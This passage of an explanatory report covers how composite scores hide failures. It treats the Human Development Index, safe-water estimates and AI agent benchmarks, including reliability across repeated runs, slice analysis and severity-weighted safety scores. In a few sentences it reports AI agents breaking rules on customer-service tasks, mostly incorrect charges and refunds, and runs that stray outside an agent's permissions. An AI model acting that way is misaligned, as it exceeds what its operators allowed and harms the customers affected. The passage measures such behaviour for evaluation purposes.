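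The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implies. Any formula that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year. For a country with income Y and life expectancy L, the geometric mean gives:

price of a year = Y × ln(Y / income floor) / (L − 20)

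In Benin, where income is $3,806 per person and life expectancy is 60.8 years, about $340 of extra income per person raises the Human Development Index as much as one more year of life expectancy. If the index used an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean, with the same floors and ceilings, that amount would be about $388, and it would be about 10% of income in every country.

As a country's income approaches the minimum set by the Human Development Index (HDI), the logarithm in the formula approaches zero, and so does the dollar value the formula places on a year of life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion calculated that the 2010 formula valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. Switching to the geometric mean had lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.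 In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), he warned that a poor country's HDI could rise with slight economic growth even if its health-care system collapsed and people died younger.

This happened because a geometric mean increases most when the lowest index rises. In the poorest countries that index was income, so small gains in income could offset large losses in health. UNDP had adopted the formula to limit how much a gain in one index could offset a loss in another, but it made this particular trade-off easier.

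Rodríguez, replying to critics who had drawn on Ravallion's work, argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not the value of a life. On his reading, the high price in rich countries means only that more income adds little to people's capabilities there. This is a reasonable explanation for the $9,000, but it does not answer Ravallion's warning about the collapsing health-care system, because that warning doesn't depend on calling the trade-off a value. Rodríguez also showed that the new formula hardly changed the overall results. Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

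Ravallion preferred a different formula, which would still have limited how far a high score could compensate for a low one. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, that formula has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. Anyone who builds an index therefore needs to check both, because a plausible ranking is no evidence that the trade-offs behind it are acceptable.

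### Why percentages can hide who meets every condition

Some requirements must all be met for the same person or case, and no formula can reliably calculate how many cases meet them all from the overall percentages. For example, a household needs water that is close by, available and clean. If 80% of households meet each condition, the share that meets all three could be anything from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if the same 20% of households fail every condition. It is 40% if a different 20% fail each one, because 60% of households then fail a condition. If the failures are independent, the share is about 51% (0.8³).

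More generally, for n conditions:

sum of the shares − (n − 1) ≤ share meeting all of them ≤ smallest share

The lower limit is zero if the sum comes out negative.

The WHO and UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme (JMP) counts a household's drinking water as "safely managed" if it comes from an improved source, such as a piped supply or a protected well, that is on the premises, available when needed and free from contamination. JMP estimates the share of people who meet each of the last three conditions and, according to its *Estimation methods*, takes the smallest "to be conservative". The share who meet all three conditions can't be higher than this and may be lower, so the method is conservative only compared with using one of the larger shares or the average.

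According to WHO's *Use of safely managed drinking-water services*, the programme does this because the three figures may come from different sources, such as household surveys and water regulators. It is then often impossible to tell which households meet all three conditions.

A field test in Belize recorded the conditions for the same households. *Optimizing household survey methods to monitor the Sustainable Development Goals* reports the results for 1,133 people:

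| Condition | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Improved source | 98.0% |
| On the premises | 99.9% |
| Available when needed | 87.3% |
| No *E. coli* at the source | 64.1% |
| All of these | 57.1% |

Taking the minimum would have overstated the share with safe water by seven percentage points. It would have put the share without safe water at 35.9% instead of 42.9%, missing one in six of those without it.

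The level at which analysts take the minimum also matters. Here are invented figures for a country with half its people in towns:

| | On the premises | Available | Clean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Countryside | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Whole country | 70% | 85% | 70% | 70% |

The minimum of the national figures is 70%, but averaging the minimums for town and countryside gives 55%. JMP uses the second method, which removes some of the error. Dividing the population into smaller groups never raises the estimate, and at the level of individual households it equals the true joint share. Water For People's *SDG 6 Changed the Game* (2017) describes a compromise in which the charity first combines accessibility with availability, then takes the lower of that result and the share with clean water.

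In 2024 Esther Greenwood and colleagues published a much higher count in *Science*. They combined surveys of more than 60,000 households in 27 countries with satellite and other geographical data, and trained a model to predict safe water use in 135 low- and middle-income countries (Vonarburg 2024, *Four billion people estimated to lack safe drinking water services*). They estimated that only one person in three in those countries had safely managed water in 2020. Their estimate of the number without it was more than 4.4 billion, over twice the WHO figure (Science News, *More than 4 billion people may not have access to clean water*). Greenwood attributed part of the difference to her team's working at the household level (Semafor, *global access to safe drinking water may be significantly overestimated*).

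The published figures allow a rough check of how much that explains. If 4.4 billion people are two-thirds of the total, the countries have about 6.6 billion inhabitants. Faecal contamination affected almost half of them, or a little over three billion. The minimum rule would give about the same number if contamination were the worst problem everywhere, so counting people who failed any condition adds at most about 1.2 billion. The WHO figure was below 2.2 billion, so around another billion must come from the data. About half of the 135 countries had no earlier national estimate, and the model had to extrapolate from surveys in only 27. The 4.4 billion is thus partly a correction of the arithmetic and partly a prediction that new surveys could revise. The official count remains much lower, and the World Bank's *Water Access* gives 2.1 billion for 2024.

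### Partial credit and full completion

AI evaluators can make the same mistake with agents. If 70% of runs solve the task and 80% stay within the agent's permissions, between 50% and 70% do both. To find the exact share, the evaluator has to count the runs that meet both conditions.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines task score and valid completion in a study of *harnesses*, the software that gives a model information, carries out its actions and decides when a run ends. The study covers 52,168 runs of four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks. A run counted as a valid completion if it ended normally and left a result that the benchmark's grader could assess, even if the result was wrong. Some valid runs did not solve the task, and some runs that ended abnormally still earned credit. The harness with the better task scores did not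 always have more valid completions, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated a joint score, in which a valid run keeps its task score and an invalid run gets zero.

Their joint score keeps *partial credit*, which rewards an agent for completing part of a task. The alternative is to count only tasks that the agent completes in full. The difference can be large, as these invented results for 100 tasks of ten steps each show:

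| | Average share of steps completed | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X completes nine steps of every task | 90% | 0% |
| Agent Y completes 60 tasks and does nothing on the other 40 | 60% | 60% |

A team that has someone to do the last step might prefer an agent that completes most of the steps in each task, but a customer who needs finished work should prefer one that finishes more tasks. Partial credit also helps developers, because an agent that improves from two correct steps out of ten to eight would show no progress if only full completions counted. But with partial credit, nine correct steps can offset one that sends a payment to the wrong account, unless the grader fails the whole task when that step is wrong.

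To compare harnesses across models, Zhang and colleagues divide each harness's joint score by the best score that any harness achieved with the same model on the same benchmark. They average these ratios across benchmarks and then take a geometric mean across models. A harness with ratios of 100%, 100% and 40% for three models would get 74% and rank below one with 75% for all three, although its arithmetic mean would be 80%. This score suits someone looking for a harness that works with many models. It doesn't show whether any combination of harness and model is good enough, because the best harness gets 100% even if it completes only a few tasks.

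### Scores that follow different rules

Averaging scores also makes sense only if they mean the same thing. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (23 tasks in total) by running ten language models on each. They found that some benchmarks calculated "accuracy" over all questions, while others left out answers that the grading software could not read.

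On a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, the grading software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. Dividing by the readable answers gave a score of 100%, while dividing by all the questions gave 0.2%. Neither figure was a good estimate of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and grading. Averaging either original score with results from other tasks would have carried the error into the combined score.

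The benchmarks also treated partial credit differently. One gave no credit for a question with several correct answers unless the model chose all of them. Its general instructions sometimes conflicted with the wording of the question, and models chose only one answer on 10% to 33% of such questions, depending on the model. Two benchmarks asked models to identify the attackers behind an incident. One had a lenient score that also accepted related groups, and the other marked each answer right or wrong. These differences changed a model's score by up to 70 percentage points. The two benchmarks ranked the models quite differently (Kendall's tau of 0.24, where 1 means the same order).

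When Berriche and colleagues applied a common set of rules, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. They acknowledge that some of their choices have defensible alternatives, so the new rankings are not definitive either. Before averaging, an evaluator should at least check that every score uses the same denominator, treats unreadable answers the same way and runs in the same direction. One audited benchmark reported an error, where lower is better, while another converted the same kind of error to a percentage, where higher is better.

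### Choosing weights when developers train towards the score

Consistent scores still need weights, and developers may respond to the weights the evaluator chooses. Under an equally weighted arithmetic mean, a developer who wants a higher total should work on the scores that are easiest to raise. If A's total were a geometric mean, the developer should work on the tenth dimension unless raising it by a point took more than three times as much effort as raising another score by a point.

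Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model this as a game. A benchmark designer publishes weights for the test questions, and a laboratory then decides how much effort to put into improving on each. More weight brings more effort, but effort is costly, and a laboratory that dislikes risk will be wary of investing in a result that varies by chance. With a single question, the designer's total benefit from a weight v is:

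w·x·v − ½·x·v² − ½·r·s·v²

Here w is the value to society of a better result, x is how easily the laboratory can improve it, s is the variance of the result and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. The first term is the value of the improvement, the second is the cost of the effort and the third is the cost of the risk. The best weight is:

v = w·x / (x + r·s)

If a question's results do not vary by chance, its weight should equal its social value, w. If they do, the weight should be lower, especially where improvement is difficult. When the questions don't affect each other, the weight is w / (1 + rs/x), where s is the variance of the results, x is how easily they can be improved, and r is the risk aversion of whoever is being rewarded. With r = 1, a critical question with w = 2, x = 0.2 and s = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.4, while a less important one with w = 1, x = 1 and s = 0.25 gets 0.8.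 The critical question gets half the weight even though it matters twice as much, because rewarding it achieves less.

These weights are meant to direct effort, so they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a system is fit for use. The model also gives every extra point on a question the same value, however low the score is. It therefore can't represent a minimum requirement, and a designer who used its weights would still need gates to enforce one.

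Haupt and colleagues used the model to audit common question-and-answer benchmarks. They estimated social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. They used families of small experimental models to estimate how much the results varied and how efficiently each kind of training improved them. Training on example answers was the most efficient way to improve on half of the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and more initial training on only 14%. Weighting all questions equally would therefore encourage developers to focus on those that respond to training on example answers. Haupt and colleagues stress that workers' preferences are only one measure of social value. The largest experimental model also had only four billion parameters, so the efficiency of each kind of training could be very different for leading systems.

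### Two indices of AI capability

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted index from a company that compares AI models, is a weighted average of results on a set of benchmarks. The company revises the set from time to time, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in 2025. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones:

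predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the observed ones. This lets it compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. A good score on a hard benchmark also counts as stronger evidence of capability than the same score on an easy one.

The method is more sophisticated than an average, but high scores can still make up for a low one. If ten benchmarks were equally difficult and had the same slope, the model would predict the same score for a system on all of them. For system A, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 84, the arithmetic mean of its scores. Its score of 30 on the tenth benchmark then gives a prediction error of 54 points, which a reader can't see from the index alone. Publishing each system's largest prediction errors beside its index would reveal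 such failures with little extra work.

### The case for a single number

There is a good argument that one number is enough for most purposes, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Berriche and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. A single component accounted for 95.25% of the variance across their 23 tasks. If a common factor explains that much, a buyer can use it to estimate how a model would do on a test that nobody has run. The exact weights also matter less, because most reasonable weightings will rank the models similarly.

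Averaging also reduces random error. A score of 76% on a 100-question test has a standard error of about four points, while the mean of ten such tests has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An index with fixed rules also makes it harder for a company to advertise only the most favorable of its model's 23 results.

The evidence for such a strong common factor comes from only ten models answering cybersecurity questions. The models ranged from ones with eight billion parameters to GPT-5.4, and such large differences in overall ability make scores on any two tasks rise and fall together. A buyer choosing between two leading models is comparing systems of similar overall ability, so differences on particular tasks matter more. The study also gives no evidence that the factor predicts other kinds of behaviour, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions.

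A first component that explains 95% of the variance can also miss one task entirely. If 22 of 23 tasks were perfectly correlated and the other was uncorrelated with them, the first component would explain 22/23 of the variance, or 95.7%. Berriche and colleagues did not find such a task, but their percentage does not rule one out. If that task were the critical requirement, a score on the common factor would give no information about whether it was met.

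Even a perfect correlation does not show that any model is good enough. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Overall score | Critical requirement (minimum 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 |

The correlation is 1, and the overall score puts the models in exactly the right order. All four still fail the requirement.

An evaluator who has measured the critical requirement on many similar models can use the overall score to predict a new model's result. If scores on the requirement have a standard deviation of 15 points and the common factor explains 95% of their variance, the prediction will typically be off by about 3.4 points. A model with a predicted score of 85 would almost certainly reach a minimum of 70, so the evaluator could reasonably spend more of the testing budget elsewhere. If the predicted score were 73, the model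 would have about a one in five chance of falling short, and the evaluator would need to test it directly. The prediction would be too imprecise for the hospital that can accept at most one wrong dose per 1,000 letters, because an error of 3.4 percentage points is 34 times that limit.

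## Breaking scores down by subgroup, repeated run and severity of failure

Even a direct test of the critical requirement usually produces an average. Suppose the hospital's letter-writing software copies 97% of drug doses correctly. The hospital still doesn't know whether the errors fall mostly on one group of patients, whether the software would get the same letter right on a second attempt, or whether any of the errors could kill someone. An evaluator can often check patient groups and severity by sorting existing results, but checking consistency requires running the same letters again.

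### Error rates for different groups

A *slice* is a subset of cases or people that share a feature and that the evaluator scores separately. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial products that classified faces as male or female.

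| Product | Overall error | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

Breaking the results down by only gender or only skin colour would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The overall error rate also depended on each group's share of the photographs. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of them. If they had made up 5%, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 7.5%, even though the product would have been no more accurate for any group.

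Benchmarks for language models have the same weakness when most of their questions come from a few topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number called HARMONY to show how well the overall score represents the parts. They first group a benchmark's questions into k subdomains, putting questions together when a model's predictions for them are similar. They then calculate:

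K_i = e^(−((x_i − m) / b)²)

p_i = w_i·K_i / (w_1·K_1 + … + w_k·K_k)

HARMONY = −(p_1·ln p_1 + … + p_k·ln p_k) / ln k

Here x_i is the model's accuracy on subdomain i, w_i is that subdomain's share of the questions, m is the overall accuracy, and b measures the typical spread between subdomains. K_i shrinks quickly as a subdomain's accuracy moves away from m. The last line is the *entropy* of the p values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is highest when the p values are all equal.

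If the six requirements in the report's first table were equally large subdomains, that system would have a HARMONY of about 0.25, a clear warning. A system that scored 82 on all six would get 1, but so would one that scored 95 on three and 35 on the other three, because all six scores are equally far from the mean of 65. A high HARMONY doesn't rule out a failed requirement, so an evaluator still needs the separate scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend using both.

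The researchers applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. To see whether uneven benchmarks give fragile scores, they removed questions that closely resembled others and recalculated each model's accuracy. They removed between 5% and 50% of a benchmark's questions, depending on how uneven it was. Scores stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. Many of the PubMedQA shifts were statistically significant. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the same fraction from every benchmark.

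The PubMedQA result shows that a model's published accuracy depends partly on how many similar questions the benchmark's builders included. It doesn't show that the accuracy after pruning is the right one, because a topic may deserve many questions if it comes up often in practice or if mistakes there are dangerous. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the pruning as a diagnosis and don't recommend building benchmarks that way.

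### Similar totals with different strengths

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks and labels their 839,000 questions by subject, skill and cultural focus. Its developers ran 15 open models on part of the collection. For each pair of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five percentage points, they calculated a *profile gap*, the average absolute difference between the two models across categories.

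| | Median difference in English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.24 |
| Profile gap by subject | 4.70 |
| Profile gap by skill | 5.02 |
| Profile gap by cultural focus | 4.49 |

The largest profile gap by subject was 8.46 points. Of all model pairs, 29.5% changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports, so a buyer relying on the total score could easily choose the weaker model for a particular job. When the developers built a test for a legal chatbot, for example, the model that came second on a general test came first.

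Part of any profile gap is noise, because the gap is calculated from absolute differences, so chance differences can't cancel out. Two equally good models with independent errors, tested on 500 questions per category, would show a gap of roughly two points. The labels also add some error, because an AI model assigned them and got the subject right 87% of the time in a validation test. Even allowing for both problems, models with similar totals probably do have different profiles, but the typical gap may be smaller than five points.

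### Searching for weak slices automatically

A subgroup's score can reveal a weakness only if somebody thinks to measure that subgroup. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026; first released December 2025) try to remove this limitation in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*. They cite an earlier analysis of the MATH benchmark in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Scores on broad topics can also hide weaknesses, so the researchers look for much narrower concepts.

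Their method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another AI model examines the text that triggers each feature and gives it a label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The score for a concept is then an average of the results on all questions, weighted by how strongly each question activates the concept:

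concept score = sum of (result × activation) / sum of activations

If a model gets the first and third of three questions right and the second wrong, and a concept's activations on them are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the concept scores 0.2.

When applied to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, the method gave some of the lowest scores to concepts about historical dates, cooking times, palindromes and politely declining inappropriate requests. Other researchers had already documented some of these, which suggests that the method can find real weaknesses.

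A concept may also score low because it appears in the hardest questions, as Bohacek and colleagues point out. Or the questions may have little to do with the concept, since an AI judge considered only 4.9% to 34.5% of Llama's concepts relevant to any given benchmark. One low-scoring concept was image contrast, although Llama 3.1 8B can't process images. Text about photo editing had triggered it.

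When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But any two of these reruns shared most of their questions, and a simple average over a completely new set would vary about twice as much. The method also ranks more than 45,000 concepts, so some will land near the bottom by chance. It is therefore better for suggesting slices to test than for establishing that they are weak.

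### When a weak slice is only chance

The lowest of many slice scores is as sensitive to chance as the lowest score across several dimensions. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every kind of question, and an evaluator divides a test into 20 slices of 50 questions each. Each slice's score has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 82%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one will be 80% or less.

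A single slice chosen before looking at the results has only a 6% chance of scoring 82% or lower, compared with 70% for the worst of 20 slices. This is a good reason to begin with groups that the requirement points to, such as children in the hospital example, or the young men in Kakuma, whose higher energy needs nutritionists already knew about.

Published comparisons can rest on very few questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues observe that Qwen3-14B scored higher than the smaller Qwen3-4B on a college physics test, 69.6% to 58.8%, but lower on two topics, electromagnetism and special relativity. The test has only about 102 questions. Six concern electromagnetism, where the smaller model's lead of 83.3% to 66.7% amounts to one question. Its lead in special relativity is two questions out of 14.

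Another result in the same test is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3-4B answered only two of 17 questions correctly in a group labelled "Physics Phenomena and Applications". If its true accuracy on that group were 58.8%, the probability of so few correct answers would be less than one in 10,000. However, the researchers formed the groups using a model's predictions on the same questions, which may have grouped together questions that such models get wrong. Testing Qwen3-4B on new physics questions would show whether it has a real weakness there.

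An evaluator can confirm a weak slice in four steps:

1. Define the slice precisely enough that another person could tell whether a new case belongs to it.
2. Collect new cases that fit the definition, without checking first how the system handles them.
3. Run the system on the new cases and leave the original ones out of the score.
4. Run it on new cases from outside the slice as well, to check that the new material is not simply harder.

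With 200 new questions, a slice whose true accuracy was 90% would score 82% or less less than once in 1,000 tests. If new cases are unavailable, the evaluator can require stronger evidence from the old ones. With 20 slices, the evaluator would divide the usual 5% significance threshold by 20, so a slice of 50 questions would have to score 74% or less to count as weak.

This precaution makes it easier to miss a real weakness. A slice with a true accuracy of 80% has about a one in five chance of scoring 86% or more on 50 questions, and a score that high would not attract attention. If a failure in the slice could be serious, the evaluator should collect more cases instead of treating an unremarkable score as reassuring.

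Chance can also make an ineffective fix look successful. If a model's true accuracy on a slice is about 90% but it scored 82% by bad luck, its score will probably rise to around 90% when a developer tries a fix and tests it on 50 new questions, even if the fix did nothing. Running the old version on the same new questions would show whether the new version is better.

### Success in every run

AI models often give different answers to the same request, so an evaluator can break a score down by attempt as well as by subject. *All-runs success*, often written pass^k, is the share of tasks that a system completes in every one of k attempts. Two agents with the same average can differ widely on it:

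| | Average success | At least one success in eight | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Agent Q always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Agent P's 43% is 0.9⁸, which assumes its attempts are independent. P would suit a programmer who can recognise a correct answer and ask again after a wrong one. Q would suit a company that needs the same refund procedure to work every day, provided Q can do it.

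All-runs success is less informative about a varied workload. If someone gives Q eight different tasks picked at random, the chance that it completes all eight is also only about 43%. But people can learn which tasks Q fails and stop giving it those, whereas P might fail any task at any time.

An evaluator can estimate all-runs success by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failure. The estimate for eight runs is therefore 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but that method overstates all-runs success on average. The evaluator repeats the combination count for each task and averages the results. Calculating one overall success rate first and raising it to the eighth power would hide the difference between P and Q, because both would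 get 43%.

### How consistent current agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, in which an agent browses the web and works with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

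Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made software tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were. They measure the consistency of results on one task as:

consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

A task that an agent always or never completes scores 1, and a task that it completes half the time scores 0.

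Consistency was low in every model, including the newest. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of stated confidence. Over the 24 months, it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even as the models became much more accurate. The agents coped well with failing tools, but rewording an instruction still made some of them fail. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did, but on GAIA recent models were no better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

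Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to a weak model that fails the same tasks every time. Readers therefore need the success rate alongside the consistency score. Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and often come out lopsided.

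The study connected models to tools in one way on each benchmark, and other software might have made the same models more reliable. Where possible, the researchers chose the setting that makes a model's output least random, so ordinary use could be less consistent. They argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be a useful assistant, but may be unacceptable if it works alone.

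### Time horizons at two success rates

The success rate quoted also affects how capable a system appears. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each AI agent's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that the agent is expected to complete with a given probability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%.

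METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If Mythos Preview's horizons were exactly 16 and three hours, β would be about 0.83. On the same curve, its horizon would be just over an hour for 90% success and about four minutes for 99%. The last two figures are extrapolations and aren't reliable enough for any particular use, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to tasks where the model has to succeed almost every time.

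METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person an estimated eight hours or more (METR 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*), so a few results can greatly change the top of the curve. The fitting method also affects the estimates. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

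In a post for METR (2026), one of the original work's main authors warns that people overstate the precision of the measurements and misinterpret them. A 16-hour horizon means that the AI can replace 16 hours of human work with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for 16 hours. The AI usually works much faster than a person.

An 80% horizon also doesn't measure whether a model succeeds on every run of a task. At that task length, a model might succeed on 80% of attempts at every task, like agent P, or always solve the same 80% of tasks, like agent Q. Data from METR's repeated runs could distinguish these cases, but the horizon combines them.

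### Why grave failures disappear in an average

Counting failures treats a misspelt street name the same as a fatal dose. Here are invented results for two systems, each of which wrote 10,000 discharge letters with at most one error per letter:

| | System R | System S |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a minor error | 300 | 100 |
| Letters with a life-threatening error | 0 | 5 |
| Letters without an error | 97.00% | 98.95% |

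S has the better score by almost two percentage points. Weighting errors by severity would reverse the ranking only if one life-threatening error counted as more than 40 minor ones. Because the ranking depends on the weights, an evaluator should publish the number of errors in each severity class so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

Rabanser and colleagues give rule violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is:

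safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% both score 0.99, because the scale treats four low-severity violations as equal to one high-severity violation. The researchers partly guard against this by reporting frequency and severity separately. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent causes 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%.

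On τ-bench, the most recent leading models broke fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. An AI judge identified and graded the violations, so a systematic mistake by the judge could affect the results for every model.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. This makes average harm difficult to measure even with sensible weights. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Most tests of that size would therefore underestimate the average harm, and the few that included a catastrophe would greatly overestimate it.

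### What a test without failures can rule out

A system can pass every test run and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. For example, 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

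The limit rises if the evaluator does see a failure:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate | Limit after 300 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 6,300 |

An evaluator who fixes a failure has to restart the count before using the row for zero failures, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

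The runs also have to be independent. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and a system either always or never fails a given task, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of tasks the system fails is then about 10%, not 1%. The tasks must also resemble those in actual use, since the error rate for children could not be estimated from 3,000 error-free letters for adult patients.

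Deliberately testing dangerous cases can reduce the number of letters the hospital has to check. Suppose one letter in 100 involves a drug whose dose is easy to misread by a factor of 1,000, because the records give it in micrograms. If the software handles 300 such letters without a dangerous error, its error rate on them is probably below 1%. Such errors should then affect fewer than one in 10,000 of all letters. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen letters would take about 30,000 letters. This test doesn't cover other causes of wrong doses, so the hospital would still need to examine those separately.

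### Medical tests that score the worst answer

Some medical evaluations now report how bad a model's worst answers are. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote grading criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. Alongside the average score, HealthBench reports a *worst-of-k* score: the evaluator collects k answers for each conversation, keeps the lowest score, and averages those lowest scores across all conversations.

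On a pass/fail test, the worst-of-k score is the same as all-runs success, because the lowest of k results is a pass only when all of them pass. With graded answers, the worst-of-k score also reflects how bad the worst answer is. Scores for different values of k are not comparable, because more attempts give a model more chances to do badly. If a model gives a bad answer on 10% of attempts, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one.

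A worst-of-k score can still hide a grave failure, so someone also has to count the dangerous answers and read them. Within a single answer, good points can make up for a dangerous one. If an answer could earn 50 points, and it earns 45 for useful advice and loses ten for a dangerous instruction, it still scores 70%. Averaging over questions can also hide grave failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts and answers each question 16 times, only about 1.6% of questions will have a dangerous answer, so these answers can lower a score out of 100 by at most 1.6 points.

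*First, Do NOHARM* (2025), by David Wu and colleagues, counts severe harm directly. The researchers asked 31 language models for advice on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and scored the advice using experts' ratings of the harm or benefit of each possible action. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. An evaluator who looked only for dangerous statements would miss these omissions.

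The models' safety correlated only moderately with their results on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks (0.61 to 0.64). Those benchmarks therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety, far less than the 95% that a single factor explained in the cybersecurity tests. A hospital could use the benchmarks to shortlist models, but would have to measure severe harm separately. One hundred cases would be too few for that, since a model that caused no severe harm in any of them could still have a true rate of up to 3%.

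## Designing a benchmark suite that exposes a failed requirement

An evaluator can break down only the results that the test cases produced, so somebody has to plan the breakdown before collecting the cases.

A *benchmark suite* is a set of tests that an evaluator runs and reports together. Six steps make a failed requirement likely to show up in the results:

1. Make a table with a row for each requirement, and list the cases that test it. Leave no row empty.
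2. For each requirement, write cases in which that requirement is hard to meet and the others are easy, so that a failure has one likely cause.
3. Add combined cases in which the system has to meet all the requirements at once.
4. Keep some cases hidden from the developers.
5. Report a separate result for each requirement.
6. Run deliberately broken systems through the suite and check that they fail.

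### A missing row in car crash tests

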